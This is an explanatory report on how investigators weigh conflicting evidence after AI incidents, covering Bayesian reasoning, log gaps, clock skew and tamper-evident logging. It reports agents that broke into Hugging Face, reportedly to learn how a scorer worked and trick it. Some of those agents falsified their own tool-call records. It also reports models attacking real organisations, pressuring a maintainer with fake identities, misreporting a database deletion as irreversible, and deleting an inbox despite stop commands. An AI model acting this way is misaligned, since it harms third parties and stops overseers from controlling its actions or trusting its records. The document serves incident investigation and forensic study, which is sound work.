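# Weighing conflicting evidence after an AI failure

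## What an investigation has to establish, and from what evidence

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. Investigating an incident means establishing what happened, why, and who was responsible. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting and analysing such cases, but AI does not yet have an equivalent. According to AI Investigations, a website for practitioners, there is no established methodology or shared standard of evidence. Investigators therefore have to decide for themselves what to do when the people involved, the system's records, the company that built it and the traces the incident left in the world support different accounts.

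In one case from July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting through other software, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that they had broken in to obtain the solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared five weeks later. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the safety research group Redwood Research. The reporter Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the two groups' conclusion that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick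 it. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke in, and the accounts differ only on why.

### Four questions

An investigation has to establish what happened, what the AI system did, why it did it, and who was responsible. Evidence that establishes one of these can be useless for another.

To establish what happened, an investigation has to find out which systems, files or people the incident affected, when, and with what damage. Hugging Face could answer much of this from its own servers, but when it published a notice on 16 July, it could not yet name the system behind the attack. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the notice's description of the attacker as an automated "harness", with the language model "still not known".

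To establish what the AI system did, an investigator needs records that tie particular actions to that system and separate them from the actions of people and other programs. OpenAI had such records for its agents and made the connection on 20 July. In other cases, nobody can establish who or what was responsible. AI Investigations describes an agent that, in February 2026, responded to the rejection of its proposed code by researching the project's maintainer and publishing a post attacking that person. The post is public, but nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent, and people still dispute whether it acted without human direction. The site adds that an investigator rarely knows at the start whether an agent acted on its own, was used as a tool or was itself attacked.

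*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three groups of causes for an agent's failure. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions (a "prompt injection") and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Weak input filtering would be a system factor, the malicious page would be a contextual factor, and the agent's treatment of the page's text as a command would be a cognitive error. Investigators need different evidence to establish each of these causes, and each needs a different repair.

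Even a company with full access may not find the cause. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. AI Investigations notes that the framework does not cover goal-directed behaviour or the weighing of competing hypotheses, both of which are involved in the dispute over Hugging Face.

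Responsibility depends on what people knew, what they controlled and what their duties were. For example, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning inside the company's research environment on 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Staff traced the scanning to agents in a hacking evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. To judge whether that advice was reasonable, an investigator needs the alert as the responders saw it, the procedures in force and the responders' own explanation, because an agent's records cannot show this.

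### Three disclosures from 2026

None of the three agent incidents in the case files of AI Investigations had led to a published investigation by June 2026. Three disclosures that summer gave much fuller accounts. All three concern tests of hacking ability, which the testers ran with some of the usual safeguards off.

OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model drove most of the activity. Starting on 8 July, the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a server that OpenAI provided for installing software packages, which gave them access to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected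 suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into one company's web application. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version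 of Claude Opus 4.6.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, which agrees with AISI's count.

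### The kinds of evidence

People know more about what they saw, what they asked the system to do and what they decided than about how the software works. In another case on AI Investigations, an agent deleted much of the inbox of a director at Meta in February 2026, despite an instruction not to act and commands to stop. The usual explanation is "context compaction", in which software condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary to save space. That explanation is the operator's own reconstruction, and nobody else has examined it. The operator's account is good evidence of the instruction but much weaker evidence of the compaction.

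A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. A web server's log, for instance, typically has a line for each request, with the time and the address it came from. The log of one AI agent's run is called a transcript, and it contains the agent's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and tool calls. The written reasoning, which the model produces before it answers or acts, is called the chain of thought. A tool call is an action that the agent takes through other software, such as running a command or sending a message. The language model only produces text, so when that text has the form of a tool call, a surrounding program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. Anthropic says that in its four incidents, reasoning and tool calls alternated with no human stepping in, for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run.

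Chains of thought are often terse and hard to interpret. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one from 12 May, when an agent in training lacked a file that its task required. The agent wrote, "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no." This could be a decision against leaving a note, or a guess that nobody would reply. The tool calls show that the agent went on to leave a note on the Artifactory server asking other agents for the file. Transcripts are the most direct evidence of what the AI system did, and the tool calls in them are better evidence of that than the reasoning.

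The model's own words include its chain of thought and any answers it gives when questioned later. They are the only evidence that gives reasons in plain language, but those reasons may not be what drove the behaviour. The model's words can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database and claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. AI Investigations records that it could be.

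The vendor, meaning the company that built or operates the system, has the most direct knowledge of facts that outsiders cannot observe, such as which model was running, how the company trained it, which safeguards were off and which employee had authority over the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could have identified an unreleased research model as the main attacker. Many of these facts also bear on whether the vendor was at fault, so the vendor has a stake in how they look. Public incident databases supply few of them, because reporting is voluntary and, as Ezell and colleagues observe, the databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought.

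Physical traces and outside records are closest to what happened. Physical traces include car damage and road marks after a crash. Outside records are kept by a party or device that neither the AI system nor its vendor controls. When automated scanners began to install Mythos 5's package in the PyPI incident, the model took them for scripted actors within the exercise. A reader with only the transcript might have accepted that. But one of the scanners belonged to a real security company, and the company's records could show whose machines ran the code and which credentials left them, though not why the model had uploaded the package.

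### How far a piece of evidence should shift a conclusion

All of these sources can be wrong, so an investigator needs a way of judging how much each one counts. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence E and hypothesis H:

likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

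Bayes' rule, the basic rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, takes a simple form when written in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The formula comes from dividing Bayes' rule for H by Bayes' rule for its negation. The overall probability of the evidence appears in both and cancels, which helps because investigators seldom know it.

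Suppose a customer file disappears from a company's server, and either the company's AI agent or an employee deleted it. From what she knows of the two, the investigator puts the odds that it was the agent at 1 to 4. She then finds a log entry showing that the agent's account was active at the minute of the deletion. If the agent deleted the file, the probability of such an entry is 0.9, because the log misses some activity. If an employee deleted it, the probability is 0.1, because the agent is active about a tenth of the time anyway. Multiplying her initial odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, gives posterior odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of 9/13, about 69%.

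Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such disappearances, the agent would be to blame in 20, and 18 of those would have the log entry. An employee would be to blame in the other 80, and 8 of those would have it too. The agent is therefore to blame in 18 of the 26 cases with the entry. The 0.9 is the probability of finding the entry if the agent did it, and is easily misread as the probability that the agent did it. There is still nearly one chance in three that it did not, because the investigator had good reason to suspect the employee at the outset.

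A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a piece of evidence with a ratio of 1. Mythos 5 noticed that the project it was attacking contained a file named CLAUDE.md, and it often inferred from such a file that the maintainer was an AI agent and not a person. The investigators rejected the inference because the file would be just as likely if the maintainer were a human who used AI coding assistants.

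The same test helps with the disagreement over Hugging Face. The agents went there looking for material about ExploitGym, but they would have done so whether they wanted the answers or details of how the scorer worked, so this fact has a likelihood ratio near 1. It matters much more that they already had the answers, because that would be surprising if the purpose of the attack was to get them. OpenAI also reported this in August, writing that most agents already had the correct answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. This is strong evidence against the simplest reading of the July announcement, but weaker evidence against a modified version in which the agents were looking for worked solutions that would satisfy the scorer.

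To separate that version from METR and Redwood's account, an investigator has to look at why individual agents joined in. METR reviewed the agents' chains of thought and, as Forlini reports, found that the most common reason was curiosity about how the scorer worked, with the aim of tricking or tampering with it. The ratio to assign to that finding depends on how reliable the chains of thought are. An investigator may multiply it by the ratios for other evidence only if the sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause.

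## What system logs record and what they leave out

In the example of the missing customer file, the investigator allowed for the chance that the log had missed the agent's activity. To estimate that chance, she has to know how the log is made. A sensor or program has to detect an event. Software then selects what to store, a clock supplies the time, and a storage device holds the result. The owner keeps the record for some period, and somebody copies it for the investigator. Information can disappear or change at any of these steps.

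### From an event to a line in a log

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer turning across the highway, and the car's driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip largely from the car's driving log. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how the car produced that log.

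Autopilot monitored the driver's engagement by measuring the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel. In 37 minutes of use, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB pointed out that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The log contained no sign of the truck because the system never identified it. That absence was informative because the log did record the cruise control detecting a vehicle ahead seven times earlier in the trip, so at least that part of the recording worked.

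The car stored some values at a fixed rate and others only when they changed. When a recorder stores only changes, a long gap can mean either that nothing changed or that the recorder stopped. The driver's last recorded input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, when he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph. Investigators could treat the gap after that as real inaction because the car kept recording other values, such as the power demanded from the motor, until the crash.

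Each value received a GPS-derived time when it reached the car's control unit, so any delay on the way made an event look later than it was. Camera images had no times. Investigators recovered some images from the memory card, but they matched an earlier, unrelated event.

The card normally keeps its data for the life of the car unless it is destroyed. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas in 2021, the NTSB reported that fire had destroyed the onboard storage device and damaged the airbag control module, which can also hold crash data.

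Tesla's cars upload data to the company only from time to time, so anything newer than the last upload exists only in the car. For the Williston crash, Tesla supplied data on 53 variables covering the previous 42 hours. No commercial tool could read the data, so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret it.

The gaps in logs are larger across a whole fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use and classed 131 as indeterminate. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a car can upload crash data only if it has a cellular signal and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla also received data mostly for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 set off an airbag. A crash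 count based on these uploads is therefore too low.

### The event data recorder and the driving log

Most cars also have an event data recorder, a unit that stores speed, braking, steering and similar data around a crash. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that meets its standard, although the Williston Tesla did not. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the unit holds recent readings in temporary memory and copies them to permanent memory only if an event passes a set level of severity or fires an airbag. A capacitor powers this step because the crash may have cut off the battery. A milder collision may leave no record, and some groups asked NHTSA to change the trigger to cover crashes involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

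The long-standing requirement is that recorders keep five seconds of data from before the crash, at two samples per second. At that rate, a brake press shorter than half a second can fall between samples and go unrecorded. Five seconds is also often too short. In a study for NHTSA, researchers at Virginia Tech found that the recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, objected that few of the cases had steering data and that some older recorders registered only turns of more than 16 degrees. Those objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general finding, because NHTSA's separate data from ordinary driving also showed manoeuvres that began well before the five-second mark.

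In 2024 NHTSA raised the recording requirement from five seconds to 20 seconds, at ten samples per second. Manufacturers replied that they would need more memory and larger capacitors, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the change. The new requirement will apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, so investigators will still be reading five-second records for many years.

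The times in these records are less precise than their labels suggest. Under the standard, a sample labelled as one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact. The readings are also not synchronised, so a speed and a brake reading with the same label could be more than a second apart. A car at 74 mph covers about 36 metres in 1.1 seconds. An investigator who reads "brake on" beside "74 mph" therefore cannot assume the car was still travelling at 74 mph when the driver braked.

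The most serious omission is that the standard does not require the recorder to store whether a driver-assistance system was on. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that the required data could not show even who or what controlled an automated vehicle. Control can also be split between the driver and the software. In 111 of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off the automated steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. A record of speed, pedals and steering angle could look much the same whether the driver or the software was steering.

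Tesla's fuller log did record the state of each automated system, which settled the matter at Williston. An investigator therefore often has to choose between a standard record that anyone with a commercial tool can read and a detailed one that only the manufacturer can. The NTSB (2026) again listed the lack of federal data-recording requirements for partial automation as a safety issue in its report on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. It wants recorders to capture the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions.

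### What an AI agent's log contains

An AI agent's developer decides which inputs and outputs the software saves, and the agent has no crash sensor to trigger a recording. Ezell and colleagues describe three categories of data that an investigator needs.

The first is the activity log, which records everything that went into and came out of the agent. It covers more than the model's transcript because an agent also includes "scaffolding", the code that assembles the model's input, checks its output and passes commands to tools. A full activity log contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, any web pages or other material the agent read, and the agent's reasoning and actions. It also contains separate records for each component, such as a filter, with times and identifiers that link the records.

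The second category is system documentation and access. Investigators need to know the exact version of the model, the history of changes to it, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. In serious cases they may also need access to the model itself. If they don't know the version, they may test a model that behaves differently from the one in the incident.

The third category is information about tools. If an agent bought the wrong goods, for instance, the investigator would want to know what was in the shopping basket before the agent started, whose account it used and what errors the shop's website returned. The activity log omits some of this information. When an agent works through a browser, the log may consist of screenshots, which do not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

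Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete inputs by default, because a model's output depends on all the text it received. They give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not show it every error message. The terminal's log would contain the missing messages, so an investigator who read only that log would conclude that the agent had ignored them. The model's input would show that it never received them and that the fault was in the scaffolding.

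Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential information, a vulnerability known as EchoLeak. Public advisories describe the attack but don't explain why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Outsiders would need the full input the model received and its reasoning to investigate which happened and to judge whether Microsoft's repair addressed the right fault.

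### Compressed memory and deleted records

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one step, called its context window, so long tasks often involve context compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. That summary can mislead an investigator in opposite ways.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete nothing without asking. Hours later, the software compresses the conversation into a summary that leaves out this instruction, and the agent deletes a folder. If the log holds only the original messages, the agent appears to have disobeyed an instruction it still had. If the software overwrote the original messages with the summary, the instruction is missing from the log and the user appears mistaken or lying. To tell what happened, the investigator needs both the original messages and the exact text the model received just before the deletion.

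Unless the serving software saves the assembled context, it is usually lost once the request ends, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing memory systems for agents may not support investigations well enough.

Companies also delete logs to protect privacy and save space. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. If automated checks miss an incident and a customer first reports it in the sixth week, the default period has already ended. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

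Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the AI company stores no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. A missing log is then not evidence for or against misbehavior by the agent, since the log would be missing either way (a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms of the previous section). The customer may still have a copy, so the investigator should ask them too. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention and suggest strict limits on who can have it.

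### When clocks disagree

An agent's actions usually leave log entries on several machines, each with its own clock. Because these clocks may disagree, an investigator who sorts the entries by timestamp can put an effect before its cause.

Suppose an agent's clock is four seconds fast. The agent sends a command to delete a database at 14:00:05, but its machine logs the command at 14:00:09. The database server, whose clock is correct, logs the deletion at 14:00:06. The logs place the deletion three seconds before the command, so the agent appears not to have caused it and investigators may suspect someone else.

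The investigator can check this with an earlier exchange that both machines logged. Say that the logs contain these entries for a routine query:

| Event | Clock used | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine sends the query | Agent's | 13:58:10.0 |
| Server receives it | Server's | 13:58:06.2 |
| Server sends the reply | Server's | 13:58:06.5 |
| Agent's machine receives it | Agent's | 13:58:10.7 |

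A message cannot arrive before it leaves. The server received the query at or after the moment when the agent's clock showed 10.0 seconds, and its own clock then showed 6.2, so the server's clock is at least 3.8 seconds behind. The reply reached the agent's machine at or after the moment when the server's clock showed 6.5, and the agent's clock then showed 10.7, so the server's clock is at most 4.2 seconds behind. In general, if the server's clock is *d* seconds behind the agent's:

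(query sent − query received) ≤ *d* ≤ (reply received − reply sent)

Adding 3.8 to 4.2 seconds to the server's time puts the deletion between 14:00:09.8 and 14:00:10.2 on the agent's clock, 0.8 to 1.2 seconds after the command. If the range for *d* had been wider, say 2 to 5 seconds, the logs would not have shown whether the command or the deletion came first.

Clocks also drift, and software sometimes resets them, so the investigator should repeat the check with an exchange from after the incident. An identifier that appears in both logs is better still, because it links a particular command to a particular deletion. The corrected order shows only that the agent could have caused the deletion, because another program might have sent its own command in the same second. These methods also assume that nobody has altered the log entries.

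### One incident, three bodies of evidence

Even a complete set of logs is of little use to an investigator who cannot access it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An insider, typically the model's developer, has "white-box" access to the trained model and its training data. A business that deploys someone else's model has "grey-box" access to its own logs, prompts and tool records. An outsider such as a regulator has "black-box" access and sees only inputs and outputs.

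In one invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be corrupted training data, a document planted among those the assistant consults, hidden instructions in its input, a model update or weak checks on transactions.

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | What it supports | Confidence |
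|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (insider) | Model weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | A link between the behaviour and corrupted training examples | High |
| Financial firm (deployer) | Prompts, client histories, document store, tool and transaction-check logs | The document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator (outsider) | Reported outputs, version labels, whatever the firm supplies | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its input | Low |

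The provider has already updated the model, so tests on the new version may reveal little about the old one. The regulator also cannot verify from a version label which model was running.

The confidence levels come from an illustrative example, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across a set of real investigations. They also caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate and hard for others to reproduce. A "high" rating therefore describes how much the provider can examine. It does not account for the provider's interest in the result, or for the possibility that a zero-retention agreement has left the provider with the model but none of the conversations.

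The evidence about the attack on Hugging Face was similarly split, with the server records at Hugging Face and the agents' transcripts at OpenAI.

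## Making logs that reveal tampering

Matching identifiers and correcting clocks helps only if the log entries have not changed since the software wrote them. Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can change a line without leaving a trace in the file. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes but cannot prevent them.

Logs that reveal tampering rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and it changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two inputs with the same hash.

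### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, the software computes each new hash from the current entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Since h(3) depends on h(2), which depends on h(1), the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent makes four payments, and its log uses a toy hash function simple enough to work out by hand. The function multiplies the previous hash (0 for the first payment) by 7, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last three digits. Someone later changes the third payment from $950 to $95.

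| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | $45 | 885 | 885 |
| 3 | $950 | 145 | 290 |
| 4 | $310 | 325 | 340 |

If the forger changes only the payment, a checker who recomputes the third hash gets 290, while the log still has 145. If the forger also replaces 145 with 290, the third entry passes but the fourth fails, because 7 × 290 + 310 ends in 340 and the log still has 325. To get past the checker, he has to replace every hash from the altered entry to the end.

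The toy function is far too weak for real use because a payment of $1,950 would give the same hash as one of $950. SHA-256 prevents that substitution, but the function is public, so someone who holds the whole log can still change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. The rewritten chain would be as valid as the original.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, includes a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first break. The program can distinguish a missing entry from a wrong link or an altered entry. But if someone with full privileges rewrites the entire table, the program can detect this only by checking the table against a hash stored elsewhere.

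### Leaving the latest hash with an outsider

Suppose the company had sent the hash 325 to an outside party after the fourth payment. The rewritten chain ends in 340, so comparing the two hashes would reveal the change. The outside party does not need to see the log, and cannot work out the payments from a real hash.

The outsider can be a time-stamping service, which signs a statement that it received a particular hash at a particular time. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking hashes to time-stamp records in 1991. A company can also send its hashes to a public log or a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the company runs itself may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the company.

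Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner compared these options in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) while designing a tamper-evident log for AI agents. They concluded that a blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. If the parties already share an auditor, a time-stamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler.

Sending out a hash protects only the entries that came before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues grouped events into batches of 100 and published one hash per batch. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries. They projected that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten would cut the exposed period to ten seconds but cost ten times as much.

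A company can also delay sending its hashes, so somebody has to check that they arrive on schedule. If the company sends its first hash a week after an incident, it has had a week to rewrite the log. For the same reason, hashing a seized copy can reveal only changes made after the hashing.

### Keys that the logging machine erases

In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey considered an intruder who takes over the logging machine partway through. In their design, the machine seals each entry with a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. After each entry it hashes the current key to get the next one, and then erases the current key:

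k(i+1) = H(k(i))

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key. From that copy it can derive all the others and check every seal.

If an intruder takes control just after the third entry, she finds the fourth key on the machine and can derive every later key from it. She cannot work backwards to the first three keys, so she cannot forge replacements for the first three entries. She can delete the third entry, but the log then either stops after the second entry or has a visible gap.

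*NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes sealed records of AI agent runs, credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that makes it impossible for an intruder who takes over an untrusted machine to alter earlier log entries undetected. The method gives no assurance about what the machine writes after the takeover, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own recorder.

Key erasure also requires that nobody dishonest kept the first key. A vendor that set up its own logging machine could have copied that key, which would let it forge every seal. If the investigator doubts the vendor itself, she needs a hash that the vendor gave to someone else before the dispute began.

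### Short proofs about long logs

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an investigator has to recompute every link that follows it. For an early entry in a log of a million, that is almost a million steps. A Merkle tree reduces the work by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of four entries:

a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)

left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)

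root = H(left, right)

Suppose an outside party holds the root and the company wants to prove to an investigator that entry 3 is in the log. The company supplies entry 3 and the hashes *d* and *left*. The investigator hashes entry 3 to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *right*, and combines *left* with *right*. If the result matches the root, entry 3 was in the log when the company sent the root out. This is called an inclusion proof.

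The proof for four entries took two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of about a million entries (2^20 = 1,048,576) therefore needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes long.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the earlier one, unchanged. Suppose the company adds a fifth and a sixth entry, with hashes *e* and *f*. The new tree joins the old root to the new pair:

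new root = H(old root, H(e, f))

The company supplies H(e, f), and anyone who kept the old root can combine the two to compute the new root. If the company had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the result would not match the company's new root. Logs of other lengths can require a few more hashes, but the number still grows only with each doubling of the log's length.

In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published an efficient design that provides both kinds of proof. Certificate Transparency later used Merkle trees across the internet, in public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers.

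Inclusion proofs also let a company reveal part of a log without the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. The company might leave out a fourth event that matters. The design reduces this risk by leaving each event's time and tool name unencrypted, which helps the auditor decide what else to ask for.

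Hashes can also let a system delete private data while keeping some evidence. After a set period, *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions they led to. An investigator can still see that the agent asked to do something and whether the system allowed it. A customer who has kept an exact copy of the contents may be able to check it against the hash.

### Shortened logs and conflicting versions

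Removing the last few entries from a hash chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an accountability system for agents that work across several organisations. In a short test, its log exposed altered times, altered tool names and forged signatures. It missed deletions from the end of the chain because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

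Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar weakness when they altered and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain hash chain caught the tampering at nine positions but missed it at the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. Adding a Merkle tree, which fixed the contents of each batch when the batch closed, caught all ten. If the company also reports the number of entries each time it sends out a hash, an investigator can tell whether the log she receives is too short, but not whether entries made after the last report are missing.

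A company could also keep two valid logs and show one to a regulator and the other to a customer. Each log would pass every check, so neither reader could discover this alone. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the recorder always detected such a fork when it had an outside record of the hashes and never detected it otherwise. Readers can also detect a fork by comparing the roots they received. If the company cannot supply a consistency proof connecting the roots, the two logs conflict.

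### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain contains only what the recording software put into it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before an AI agent sends it. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four from the agent's account.

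The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid chain does not help an investigator choose between these explanations. She needs another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway.

Zhao proves that this limit holds however strong the cryptography is. Two histories can be identical except that, in the second, the agent also sent an unapproved email and did not log it. The agent's log is the same in both. The firm's claim that a person approved every email is true in the first and false in the second, so no rule that uses only this log can confirm it. Disproving the claim is easier because it takes only reliable evidence of one email and a complete list of approvals that does not include it.

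Entries also go missing without any attempt to deceive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the logs of coding agents with separate records of the traffic to and from the model. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the program rejected the reply and asked again, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, with no sign that anything was missing.

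### False entries with valid seals

Dai and colleagues also tested hash chains on logs that were false when the software wrote them. They added a hash chain to aider, another coding program, and made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

An unbroken chain that matches a hash held outside the system is strong evidence that nobody changed an entry after the hash was sent out. It is almost no evidence that the entry was true when the software wrote it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a false entry produces a valid chain just as reliably as a true one.

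In their August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood found that AI agents had falsified some of their own tool-call records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. The 7% figure is approximate because they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

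At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, their stated reasoning was always about deceiving the automated scorer, never about deceiving people. But a false record can still mislead a human investigator. The tool calls in a transcript are good evidence of what an agent did only if the agent cannot influence how the software records them.

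By 13 July, the agents had still not found a way to edit what was already in their transcripts. A hash chain would have guarded against such edits, but not against the falsification that did take place, because those records were false when they were first written.

### Putting the recorder out of reach

The remedy is a second recorder that the agent and its scaffolding cannot control. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep a log designed so that entries can be added but not changed or deleted, but the same software writes it.

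They then built a recorder that runs outside the scaffolding. It logs every request to the model and every reply, and it separately logs each program the agent starts and each file that changes. A checking program compares these records with the agent's own log to find events the log omits and log entries with no matching record, which may be invented.

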